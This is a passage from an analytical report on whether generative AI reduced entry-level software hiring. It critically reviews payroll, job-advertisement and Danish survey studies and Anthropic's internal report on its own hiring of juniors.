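The left side is the value of what the last hire produces this year, $w_0$ is the wage, and $c_h$ is the cost of recruiting. $\phi$ is the cost of laying someone off next year, which the firm discounts by $\beta$. Suppose a junior earns $100,000, recruiting costs $10,000, a layoff costs $30,000 and $\beta$ is 0.95. A firm that expects no layoffs hires anyone who will produce at least $110,000. A firm that expects layoffs requires at least $138,500, even though AI has not yet replaced anyone.

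A weakness of this explanation is that many juniors leave anyway. The average adopter in the paper lost about 12 of its 225 juniors each quarter, or about a fifth a year. It could shrink its junior staff quickly without layoffs, so it would have little reason to stop hiring in advance. Hosseini and Lichtinger say their data cannot test the explanation directly.

The researchers also lined firms up by the quarter in which each posted its first integrator advertisement. Junior employment followed the same path as at other firms for the eight quarters before the advertisement, started to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. Because firms adopted at different times, a single bad year such as 2023 is less likely to explain the fall, which makes this the paper's best evidence that AI was the cause. But if firms had cut hiring because they expected to adopt AI,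 the fall should have started before the advertisement. This result is compatible with the earlier one only if firms changed their expectations at about the time they began recruiting integrators.

### Firms choose whether to adopt

Firms chose whether to adopt AI, and the American adopters differed from other firms. They averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at non-adopters. Nearly a quarter were in the information sector, which includes software publishers, compared with 6% of non-adopters. They also had 47% of their juniors in highly exposed jobs, compared with 22%. If large technology companies stopped hiring beginners in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring, this could look like an effect of AI when adopters are compared with non-adopters.

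To address this, the researchers allowed each industry to have its own trend for each group in the comparison of juniors with seniors, and the result barely changed. They also checked whether adopters had cut junior employment more than other firms after surprise interest rate rises between 2015 and 2021. They found no sign of this, but rates rose less steeply in those years than in 2022.

The industry adjustment is limited by its broad categories. The information sector combines software publishers with newspapers, broadcasters and telephone companies, and professional services combines software consultancies with law and accounting firms. A slump confined to software would therefore still affect the estimate. Adopters had not expanded their junior staff unusually fast before 2023, so they had no obvious excess of juniors to correct, which is a better answer to the over-hiring argument than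 the industry adjustment.

Selection can also hide an effect. If well-run, growing firms are the first to adopt AI, they might hire more juniors than other firms even while AI reduces the number they need. So the direction of the bias isn't obvious in advance, and it may differ between countries.

### Denmark

In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces answered Humlum and Vestergaard's survey about chatbots. The respondents worked in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

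About 43% of respondents said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and the researchers treat these workplaces as adopters. Firm characteristics such as size, age and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Adopters and non-adopters are therefore much more alike in Denmark than in the United States, which makes selection bias less of a concern.

**Pay and hours.** Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but this whole gap existed before ChatGPT. Comparing changes over time, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no gain. Among users, 97.7% said that AI had not affected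 their earnings.

Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 8% of the jobs in these occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the estimates rule out an extra fall of more than about a third of a point there. Those workplaces employ 43% of workers, so an extra fall of that size would account for 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, of the national decline. The researchers call this a small fraction. It is nearly a quarter of the decline, but it is an upper limit, and their central estimate is close to zero.

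**Software developers.** Early-career employment of Danish software developers fell, as it did in customer support, law and marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant difference in total employment or the share of young workers between developers' workplaces that encouraged AI use and those that did not. They also found no effect on developers' pay, although developers negotiate pay individually and report some of the largest time savings of any occupation. The precise limits above apply to all 11 occupations together. The margins of error for single occupations are wide, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on junior developers.

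Chatbot users did differ from non-users in one outcome, as more of them had moved into new occupations by December 2024, especially computer support and office work, where newcomers don't need a formal credential. Earnings grew 12 percentage points more for those who switched than for other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped people into jobs they lacked the training for, which would matter for anyone trying to enter technology without a degree. But people who have just started an unfamiliar job also have more reason to use a chatbot, and the survey did not record when each person began using one.

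### Why the two studies disagree

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Firms that advertised for an AI integrator | Workplaces that encourage chatbot use |
| How common | 3.7% of firms | 43% of workers surveyed |
| Juniors | Bottom two of seven job levels | Workers aged 22 to 25 |
| Data to | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Result for juniors | Employment about 9% lower than at non-adopters | No difference in share of jobs, within a third of a point |
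| Result for other staff | Senior employment continued its earlier growth | No difference in total employment, within 2% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If Danish adopters had lost 9% of their young workers and kept everyone else, young workers' share of jobs would have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points, from 8% to about 7.3%. That is twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish estimates.

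The difference in the periods covered doesn't explain much of the difference in results either. The American gap had already reached 9% by mid-2024, which the Danish data also cover. Both studies end around the time that coding agents arrived, so neither measures the effect of giving an agent a whole programming task.

Labor institutions also seem a weak explanation. Hiring and firing cost little in Denmark, as in the United States, so Danish employers could have reduced staff. Central bargaining might have held pay steady for Danish teachers, but the result was the same for developers and marketers, whose pay is more flexible.

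The difference in what counts as adoption probably matters more. An American firm that recruits an integrator has decided to rebuild some of its work around AI, while a Danish employer may only have encouraged staff to use chatbots. Many workers in the Danish comparison group also used AI. About 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work where employers provided no encouragement, tools or training, compared with 76% where employers only encouraged it. The researchers therefore compared more use with less, which makes any effect harder to see. They also found no effect on early-career jobs in workplaces that combined encouragement with a company chatbot and training, where 93% of workers had used a chatbot.

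Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements are a good measure of who uses an ordinary tool such as a chatbot. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested their measure by adding firms where at least one worker's LinkedIn profile described integrating AI. This raised the number of adopters from 10,433 to 38,441 and left the estimate about the same. The test addresses the concern about missed adopters, but the added firms still have staff who build AI systems, so they may differ from other firms in the same ways as the original adopters. The American estimate probably reflects both a real effect of AI and a slump in junior hiring at technology-heavy firms, and neither study can show how much each contributed.

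### What comparisons between firms leave out

Comparing adopters with non-adopters measures only the difference between them and misses any effect they share, which economists call the "missing intercept". Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear of AI leads both groups to cut junior hiring by 10%. The comparison would show no effect, although AI caused the whole fall. Suppose instead that adopters cut their junior staff by 5%, while non-adopters increase theirs by 4% by hiring people the adopters turned away. The comparison would show an effect of 9 percentage points, much more than the fall in the total number of junior jobs.

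Humlum and Vestergaard show that adopting workplaces did not drive the decline in early-career jobs in Denmark, but this does not rule out AI as a cause. They name hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible cause, alongside the state of the economy. In their model, adopters affect other firms only if adopters' own pay or employment changes, so finding no effect on adopters implies little effect elsewhere. That argument covers spillovers between firms, but not a non-adopter that stops hiring because its managers have read about AI.

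The American estimate, taken at face value, explains little of the national decline. Adopters employ roughly an eighth of the juniors in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, so a 9% fall at those firms would lower total junior employment by about 1% if other firms did not respond. In highly exposed jobs, adopters employ closer to a quarter of the juniors, so the fall would be about 2%, compared with a 19% gap for young workers in the ADP records. The main sample leaves out about 800 of the largest employers to keep a few giants from dominating the results. Including them and treating them all as adopters gave about the same relative fall in junior employment, so cuts at those firms could account for more of the national decline.

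A study of Sweden by Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations had fallen about 5.5% since ChatGPT's release, relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Employment of workers over 50 rose slightly. Like the American payroll study, it compares occupations, so it can't show whether the employers that cut back on young workers were using AI.

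## US job advertisements: the experience and skills asked of juniors

Job advertisements show the years of experience and the skills that companies were looking for, while payroll records and LinkedIn profiles show whom they employed. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compares US ads for software developers before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the year after the release, ads for juniors fell about 14% relative to ads for seniors, and the average ad required about four months more experience.

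### Fewer junior vacancies

The ads come from Lightcast, a company that gathers them from more than 50,000 online sources and records each one's title, employer, location, skills, education and years of experience. Westby and colleagues count an ad as junior if it requires three years or fewer, and as senior if it requires four or more. They leave out the third or so of software ads that state no number. For each job title in each metropolitan area and month, they counted junior and senior ads separately and estimated

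$$\ln V_{cjm} = \alpha + \delta J + \theta\,(P_m \times J) + \mu_m + \gamma_c + X_{cjm} + \varepsilon_{cjm}.$$

Here $V_{cjm}$ is the number of ads for title $j$ in area $c$ in month $m$. $J$ is 1 for junior ads and 0 for senior ones, and $P_m$ is 1 from November 2022 onward. $\mu_m$ controls for anything that affected all software ads that month, while $\gamma_c$ and $X_{cjm}$ control for differences between places, firm sizes and industries. $\theta$ is the extra change for juniors. Its estimate is −0.151, and since $e^{-0.151}$ is about 0.86, junior ads fell 14% relative to senior ones.

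Junior ads can fall 14% relative to senior ads while falling much more in absolute terms. If senior ads halve from 1,000 to 500 and junior ads go from 400 to 172, the relative fall is 14%, but the number of junior ads has fallen 57%. In the paper's October samples, which include only titles with at least five ads in an area, the total fell from 45,473 in 2022 to 18,923 in 2023. The shares given for each group imply that senior ads fell about 57% and junior ads about 70%, so most of the fall in junior ads that year was matched by a fall in senior ads.

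By those counts, the relative fall is closer to 30% than 14%. The regression estimate is probably smaller because it averages over a year, weights small and large cities equally, and leaves out a title in any city where it has no junior ads left, since zero has no logarithm.

A slump across the technology industry could hurt juniors in all its occupations, so the researchers repeated the comparison with other computing jobs, such as data scientists and support specialists. Junior software ads fell a further 11 to 13% relative to junior ads in those jobs. The researchers also looked at mechanical engineers, who need similar degrees and earn similar pay but do more hands-on work. The balance between junior and senior ads for mechanical engineers did not change abruptly in late 2022.

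In the comparison with other computing jobs, the same regression shows junior ads in those jobs falling about 14% relative to senior ones. Adding the further fall for software gives a total of about 25%, yet the regression on software alone gave 14%. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures, so it is uncertain how much of the fall is specific to software. Mechanical engineering is also a limited check because it had no comparable pandemic boom to recover from. It can rule out a slump common to all engineers but not one confined to technology.

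The fall was about 20% at the largest fifth of firms and 13% at the rest. Westby and colleagues think large firms were better placed to reorganize around AI. But they measured size by the number of ads a firm posted between November 2021 and October 2022, so the firms they count as large are those that were recruiting most at the end of the boom and had the most recruiting to cut back, with or without AI.

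### More years for the same title

The average required experience can rise in two ways. Employers can ask for more years in the same jobs, or they can advertise more senior jobs. To separate them, the researchers wrote the average as

$$E = \sum_i s_i e_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the share of ads with title $i$ and $e_i$ is the average experience those ads require. They then changed one ingredient at a time. Here is an invented example with two titles:

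| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software Engineer | 80% of ads, 4.0 years | 78% of ads, 4.5 years |
| Lead Software Engineer | 20% of ads, 9.0 years | 22% of ads, 9.0 years |
| Average | 5.00 years | 5.49 years |

With the old shares and the new years, the average is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.40, so asking for more experience within the same title accounts for 0.40 of the rise. With the new shares and the old years, the average is 0.78 × 4 + 0.22 × 9 = 5.10, so the change in the mix of titles accounts for 0.10. These add up to 0.50, slightly more than the actual rise of 0.49, because both changed at once.

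In the real data, the average experience asked for rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Increases within job titles contributed about 0.35 years, and changes in the mix of titles only 0.01. Westby and colleagues conclude that employers began asking for more experience for what is nominally the same job.

A rise in the average experience asked for in "Software Engineer" ads does not by itself show that employers have raised their standards. As the researchers point out, the title covers both new graduates and people with eight years' experience. Suppose a bank used to post five ads for a Software Engineer, three asking for two years' experience and two asking for six. If it drops the three junior ads and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises from 3.6 years to 6, although the bank has not changed its standard for any job.

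The fall in the share of junior ads could explain nearly all of the rise in required experience. Among ads that stated a number of years, the junior share fell from about 29% in October 2022 to 22% in October 2023. If junior ads ask for two years on average, senior ads must have asked for about 6.6 to give the overall average of 5.30. Changing only the shares then raises the average to about 5.6. Whether employers have raised their requirements for junior jobs or withdrawn the jobs hardly matters to an applicant with one year of experience. It does matter to a school or bootcamp, because better preparation might help its graduates meet higher requirements but won't help if the jobs have been withdrawn.

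Many employers also stopped stating how much experience they wanted. The share of software ads with no experience listed rose from 30.2% to 34.6% over the same year, which offsets most of the fall in junior ads, from 20.2% to 14.5%. The same happened outside software. HR Dive reports that the share of all US ads requiring a set number of years of experience fell from 40% in April 2022 to less than a third two years later. To test whether junior jobs were simply being advertised without an experience requirement, the researchers trained a statistical model to guess from an ad's title, skills and pay whether an unlabeled job was junior or senior. It was right 74% of the time, and the ratio of senior to junior ads still jumped after it had sorted the unlabeled ones. Missing labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, though the model's error rate is too high to be conclusive about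 a shift of a few percentage points.

### From 2022 to 2026

A newer study extends the picture to this year. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the nonprofit Girls Who Code went through tens of millions of ads, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, reported the results in *Fortune*. Between early 2022 and early 2026, the share of software developer ads requiring two years of experience or less fell from 19.3% to 14.1%. The share requiring ten years or more rose from 10.7% to 15.9%. Everything in between stayed at 70%, so on balance the ads that beginners lost went to veterans. The number of entry-level ads is down nearly 30% since ChatGPT's release. (The 27% in *Fortune*'s summary matches the fall in the share, 5.2 points out of 19.3, and not a count of ads.)

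Advertised pay for entry-level developers rose over the four years from about $95,000 to $114,000, although it has fallen from a peak of about $118,000 in late 2025. Median advertised pay for senior developers rose 26%, from $137,000 to $173,000. The combination of fewer junior jobs and higher pay could mean that employers now expect more of juniors, but it could also mean that they cut their lowest-paid openings first.

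Girls Who Code teaches programming to girls and young women, so it has an interest in the conclusion of *Computer Science Still Matters* that computing education is still worthwhile. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the study at the Burning Glass Institute, told *Fortune* that "the bar is going up" and that more people will need what a computer science education teaches. The study's counts are less suspect, because a charity that trains beginners gains nothing from publishing that jobs for beginners are disappearing. It is doubtful that the counts support the study's advice, because a better course would not give applicants the ten years of experience an employer wants.

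Other measures of the same market differ on which applicants lost opportunities. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (2025) used ads on the job site Indeed for technology and mathematics occupations. Among ads that mentioned experience, the share open to people with a year or less was 17% in mid-2022 and 18% in mid-2025. Over the same period, the share for people with two to four years fell from 46% to 40%, and the share for people with five or more rose from 37% to 42%.

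| Source | Ads | Lowest group | Share in lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westby and colleagues | Software developers, October 2022 to October 2023 | Three years or fewer | 20.2% to 14.5% |
| Burning Glass Institute | Software developers, early 2022 to early 2026 | Two years or fewer | 19.3% to 14.1% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Technology and mathematics, mid-2022 to mid-2025 | One year or less | 17% to 18% |

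The Indeed figures include help-desk work, so they may hide a fall among developers. But the three results are consistent if employers mainly withdrew jobs that asked for two years of experience, which both of the other studies count as junior and Indeed counts as mid-level. Classifying ads by tasks instead of stated years also suggests this. In technology ads between 2019 and 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that the entry-level share fell by just over one percentage point and the mid-level share by 7.7 points, while the senior share rose by nine.

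A job that asks for two years of experience is usually a developer's second. When developers cannot move up to one, they stay in their first jobs, which then do not open up for others. Entry-level roles also made up only 4.5% of software job ads in the first quarter of 2026, against 69.3% for senior roles. The entry-level share of actual jobs is probably larger, because many employers recruit graduates through campus events and internships, which may never produce an ad on a job site.

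Software ads have recovered somewhat since. A later analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab, with data to June 2026, found that they had risen almost 15% since February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, while ads overall fell 7%. They were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase over the year to May 2026, which Indeed presents as a sign of a recovery for experienced people. But senior roles already made up about 69% of software ads, so if both figures use the same classification, the recovery has added junior and senior jobs in close to their existing proportions, without restoring what juniors lost.

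### Doubts about the timing

The main estimates of Westby and colleagues stop in late 2023, when developers had autocomplete and chat assistants but coding agents were more than a year away. The study therefore measures how employers behaved when AI could help with a junior's work but could not yet do much of it alone.

The other doubt is that the change came too quickly for ChatGPT to have caused it. In the monthly estimates, the gap between junior and senior ads opens almost as soon as ChatGPT appears. Westby and colleagues treat this sharp break as evidence that ChatGPT caused it, because a gradual trend would not produce one. But companies usually plan hiring months ahead, and few can have tried a chatbot on their own code, decided that they needed fewer beginners and changed their ads within weeks.

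The Burning Glass figures strengthen this doubt. In early 2022, ads for people with two years of experience or less led those for people with ten or more by 8.6 points. By early 2023 the ads for the more experienced group had overtaken them, and by early 2026 they led by 1.8 points. So at least 8.6 points of the 10.4-point swing, more than four fifths, came in the first year, and ChatGPT was available for only the last few months of that year. Rao calls the decline "definitely statistically significant" and takes its appearance in other occupations as evidence that the cause is AI rather than noise. But with tens of millions of ads, the most likely alternative explanation was over-hiring, and Rao grants that there is some truth in it.

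Unemployment records also suggest that the decline began before ChatGPT. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance claims by state and occupation from 2015 to October 2025. The risk of claiming benefits in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. The risk also closely tracked interest rates, and once the researchers accounted for them, exposure to AI after the release explained almost nothing more. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and these gaps also opened before late 2022.

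The insurance records cover people of every age who lost jobs in 22 broad occupation groups, so they provide little evidence of whether employers came to prefer seniors to juniors. The graduates' profiles provide more direct evidence.

Employers might have acted early because they expected AI to improve, as Hosseini and Lichtinger argue about junior hiring. An experiment cited by Frank and colleagues counts against this. Researchers showed randomly chosen employers evidence of what AI could do, and those employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans to match.

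The argument that AI raised experience requirements relies on changes after 2022. Indeed Hiring Lab found that technology ads began to fall in mid-2022, but that their experience requirements started to tighten only in early 2023 and kept tightening until mid-2025. In other occupations, the share of ads requiring five years or more fell from 16% to 11%, including in marketing, administrative assistance and human resources, where language models can also do much of the work. This conflicts with Rao's observation that the pattern seen in technology also appears among marketing assistants, though the two used different measures.

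If the cause is confined to technology, it could be AI, which technology firms adopted early, or the correction of a hiring boom that was also mostly at those firms. Required experience probably began to rise with the 2022 slump, and AI may be one reason it has not come back down. The ads can't show how much of the later tightening is due to AI and how much to the slump.

### The skills that gained and lost ground

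To see whether the skills employers wanted from juniors had changed, Westby and colleagues took the 100 skills that software ads mention most. For each skill, they calculated the share of ads naming it that were for junior jobs. They fitted a straight line to that share from October 2021 to October 2022, extended the line to November 2023, and compared the prediction with the actual share.

| Skill | Predicted junior share | Actual junior share | Difference (points) |
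|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 13.1% | 16.7% | +3.6 |
| Programming languages | 16.8% | 19.0% | +2.2 |
| Attention to detail | 23.2% | 25.2% | +2.0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 27.8% | 14.3% | −13.5 |
| Machine learning | 33.5% | 16.8% | −16.7 |
| Operations | 31.0% | 14.1% | −16.9 |

The paper's appendix defines the first figures as the share of junior ads among all ads that asked for problem solving, so one in six of those ads was for a junior. The caption wrongly describes the figures as the share of junior ads that asked for problem solving.

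The biggest gain in the paper, nearly 21 points for interpersonal communication, is an artifact. The junior share of those ads had been falling, and the trend line reached zero when extended, so any junior ad at all would have counted as a large gain. Extending a line fitted to 13 months for another 13 months is unreliable for the other skills too. For example, it predicted that a third of all machine-learning ads would be junior, when juniors had about a fifth of ads in the whole market.

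The remaining gains are modest, at two to four points for problem solving and attention to detail and under two points for the skill with the fifth-largest gain out of 100. They are too small to support the paper's account that employers rebuilt junior jobs around judgment and communication. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks from senior ads had not moved into junior ones at firms that adopted AI, which also suggests that junior work shrank more than it was upgraded.

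The share of software ads asking for AI skills rose from 10.5% in October 2022 to 13.1% in October 2024, but the number of junior ads asking for at least one AI skill fell from 1,915 to 1,029. This is a fall of 46%. The paper reports 86.1% because the researchers divided the loss of 886 ads by the later count instead of the earlier one. They made the same error for senior ads, which fell from 4,338 to 3,934, a drop of 9.3% rather than the reported 10.3%. After correction, the percentage fall is still about five times as large for juniors as for seniors.

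Most of the AI skills on Lightcast's list are either model-building tools, such as the programming libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, or older techniques, such as support vector machines. None of the 110 entries covers ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or writing code with an assistant, so the list omits the skill that a junior engineer is most likely to have picked up since 2022. Job ads have since changed considerably, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of software development ads on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026. In Indeed's *2025 Tech Talent Report* (2025), AI was the skill whose share of technology ads had grown most over the previous year, followed by Python, a programming language widely used to build AI systems.

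Most of these mentions are vague. According to eWeek's *AI Is Becoming a Default Job Requirement, Indeed Report Finds*, many ads across the economy use labels such as "AI" or "GenAI," and only a small share name a tool such as ChatGPT. A junior reading an ad with only a general label can tell that some familiarity with AI is welcome, but not what would demonstrate it. Some ads mention AI only because the employer uses it to screen applicants.

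### Degree requirements

In the Lightcast data, degree requirements barely changed while experience requirements rose. Software ads required a bachelor's degree or higher in 53.1% of cases in October 2021, 55.1% in October 2022 and 54.3% in October 2023. In each year, about 42% listed no education requirement, and only 3 to 6% named something lower, such as a two-year degree or a high school diploma. Applicants without a bachelor's degree therefore depend almost entirely on ads that don't mention education.

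The figures for later years cover a broader range of jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of all US ads requiring a bachelor's degree rose from 16.6% in November 2023 to 19.3% in November 2025, mostly because the mix of jobs being advertised changed. With the mix of job titles fixed at its 2019 level, the share rose only from a low of 18.5% in March 2024 to 18.6% in November 2025. Indeed describes this as a genuine increase within occupations, but a tenth of a percentage point in twenty months is close to no change. The Business-Higher Education Forum, a group of companies and universities, reports in *Are Bachelor's Degrees Losing Their Importance in Recruiting?* that degree requirements in information technology, finance and engineering have kept growing, despite announcements to the contrary. It gives no figure for software.

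Those announcements date mostly from the labor shortage that followed the pandemic. Employee Benefit News' *Fewer employers are requiring college degrees for new hires* describes employers, including IBM, that dropped degree requirements because they could not find enough people. Indeed Hiring Lab adds that several state governments did the same. Under this approach, called skills-based hiring, employers judge candidates by what they can do, regardless of where they learned it. Across the economy, the share of ads requiring a degree gradually fell from about 20% in 2019 to under 18%.

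Removing degree requirements from job ads has changed hiring less than expected. Indeed Hiring Lab cites recent studies showing that employers typically hire graduates even for jobs with no formal education requirement. When many graduates apply, recruiters can favor them even if the ad doesn't ask for a degree. In software, experience requirements also partly replace degree requirements as a way to screen applicants. NPower (2026), a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs and so has a stake in the issue, found with the Burning Glass Institute that employers now want two to three years' experience even from early-career candidates. People without degrees used to be able to get that experience in entry-level jobs, which are now harder to find.

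A computing education seems to have kept its value for those who found work. Frank and colleagues matched graduates with millions of university syllabi and measured how much their courses overlapped with what language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses overlapped more found their first jobs faster, and they earned more when they entered occupations highly exposed to AI. The opposite should have happened if employers had stopped paying for what AI can do. But the syllabi end in 2017, the pay figures are estimates from a model, and the analysis leaves out anyone who found no job within three years.

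### When applicants are plentiful

Employers also raised their requirements in the last deep slump. Westby and two colleagues, including Modestino, draw on earlier papers that Modestino wrote with Shoag and Ballance. *Upskilling* (2020) found that employers asked for more education and experience in the same occupations when workers were plentiful, as they were after the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. *Downskilling* (2016) found that employers relaxed the requirements as the labor market recovered. Employers can change their requirements this way without any new technology, because an employer with 20 applicants for a job gives up nothing by demanding three years' experience, while one with two applicants may end up hiring nobody.

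Technology ads on Indeed fell by more than half from mid-2022 to mid-2025, yet technology workers kept applying for them at the same rate. Unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering is about 7.1%, which Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, attribute partly to the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom. Laura Ullrich, Indeed's director of economic research, calls the rise in experience requirements "experience creep." In *How AI and 'experience creep' are making it harder for new graduates* (Zillman, 2026), Ullrich attributes much of it to supply and demand, because employers who can get someone with several years' experience have little reason to hire a beginner. Ullrich also suspects that AI affects hiring because companies are spending money on data centers that they might have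 spent on staff.

The parallel is imperfect because marketing and human resources also had few vacancies after 2022, yet their experience requirements fell. If plentiful applicants were enough to raise requirements, they should have risen in those fields too. One possible explanation is that no other field had quite such a surge of new graduates. Another is that AI made experienced developers worth more to employers than experienced marketers, in which case requirements for developers will not fall back on their own.

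The flat degree requirements don't help decide between these explanations. In the earlier slump, employers raised education and experience requirements together, whereas in software only experience requirements rose. But when most applicants are computing graduates, requiring a degree rules out very few of them, so employers have reason to ask for experience instead, whether or not AI has changed the job.

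Job requirements that rise in a recession don't always come back down. Hershbein and Kahn (2018) compared American cities after the Great Recession and found that in the hardest-hit ones, the higher requirements lasted until at least 2015. Employers there had also invested more in equipment. Hershbein and Kahn concluded that the recession had pushed firms to reorganize around technology and more skilled workers. That explanation fits what employers now say about AI better than a glut of applicants does.

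ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that enrollment in computer science is now falling. Students who started the subject in autumn 2026 will look for first jobs around 2030. If employers are asking juniors for more only because they have many applicants, requirements should ease as these smaller classes graduate. If junior ads still ask for three years' experience then, the reason is that the work requires it.

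## Two employers' decisions on juniors: Anthropic and IBM

Researchers can use payroll records and job ads to study thousands of employers, but they have to infer the employers' reasons. In 2026 two technology companies publicly explained opposite decisions about juniors. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, juniors' share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the company attributed the fall to AI. IBM, which sells consulting, software and mainframe computers, promised to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States.

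### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, in which Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined personnel records with logs of AI use, measures of output, a staff survey, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and 17 interviews with employees. They argue that a company that has rebuilt its work around AI could be a "leading indicator" for the rest of the economy. They define juniors by job level, not by age.

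Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors' share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. It fell less than their share of hires because most existing employees stayed. By mid-2026, only 6% of technical job postings were for juniors, according to Junghwan Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean. Outside the technical departments, juniors still made up about a quarter of both hires and staff.

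In January 2026, the teams that used Claude most were the first to discuss whether they still needed as many juniors, because they could leave more of the coding and bug-finding to Claude. By April, the engineering and research teams had made low-level technical hires a lower priority. One employee said that the gains for performance engineers, who make software run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for."

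In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers reported hiring less because of AI. Most managers said AI had changed the skills they looked for. At a company growing this fast, "hiring less" can only mean adding fewer people than they otherwise would have.

### Shares and numbers

Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so a smaller share of juniors need not mean fewer juniors. Wilmers and colleagues published shares without counts of people, but invented totals show what the shares allow. Suppose the company made 100 technical hires in early 2025, of whom 27 were junior. The number of juniors hired later, at 9%, depends on how much technical hiring grew:

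| Later technical hires | Juniors among them | Change from 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | −67% |
| 200 | 18 | −33% |
| 300 | 27 | None |
| 400 | 36 | +33% |

The true figure is probably near the third row of the table or somewhat higher up. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the report at length, including its statement that technical hiring kept growing, but more slowly than hiring in sales, finance and recruiting. If technical hiring grew a little less than threefold, Anthropic hired slightly fewer juniors than before.

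The number of juniors on the staff almost certainly rose, even though technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of the company. At the earlier shares, a company of 1,000 would have had 610 technical employees, 128 of them junior. After tripling in size, it would have 1,680 at the later shares, 235 of them junior. The percentages may not all refer to the same months, but the number of juniors would have fallen only if the company had grown by less than about 63%.

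If juniors had kept their 21% share, the larger company would have employed 353 of them, so about 118 junior jobs were never created. For an applicant, this matters as much as a layoff would, but it differs from the decline in the American payroll records, where the number of young developers fell by a fifth. Press accounts have blurred the two. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* article, describes junior "headcount" as falling from about 21% to 14%, which readers could easily mistake for a cut in staff.

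### What the agents do, and what managers now want

By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In its research organization, the figure was 19 hours. The measure covers sessions that employees started and directed. It adds together the hours of agents running at the same time, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week. An engineer who runs ten agents for an hour generates ten agent hours, regardless of how much of their work is useful. Although the ratio is a good measure of how widely the company uses agents, it is a poor measure of how much human labor they replace.

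The amount of code committed per engineer also rose, to 5.1 times its December 2025 level. To separate the effect of coding agents from the company's general growth, the researchers tracked 192 engineers who had adopted agents and compared them with 74 who had not. The amount of code rose after adoption. Agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. Wilmers and colleagues caution that engineers did not adopt the tools at random, and that more code does not necessarily mean better code or better business results.

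Human attention is now the limit, as in the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, where review held back finished software. Agents spent about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read everything their agents produce in a 168-hour week. Employees have responded with what Hochstein calls "meta-work", such as writing specifications for groups of agents, getting one agent to review another and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of sessions.

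Anthropic's managers evidently think a new employee's attention is useful only if that person can tell whether an agent's work is right. Otherwise, the shortage of attention ought to help applicants at every level, since each hire adds another 40 hours of it a week. Hochstein, a software engineer, reads the report as showing that the managers trust agents with the well-defined tasks juniors used to do, but don't yet trust them to show a senior engineer's judgment or independence.

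The evidence on what managers want comes from interviewers' scorecards for several thousand people hired since 2024. An automated classifier recorded which qualities the interviewers mentioned. For technical jobs, they mentioned autonomy and judgment more often over time, and expertise in a particular field less often. Mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15%, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the report. One hiring manager expected models to remain better in some fields than in others and wanted people who could move between fields.

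These scorecards may partly be a result of the change in hiring that they seem to explain. Interviewers naturally discuss judgment more when the candidate has ten years' experience, so a company that hired more senior people for any reason would collect more scorecards that mention judgment. A better test would compare scorecards for candidates at the same level, including those the company rejected.

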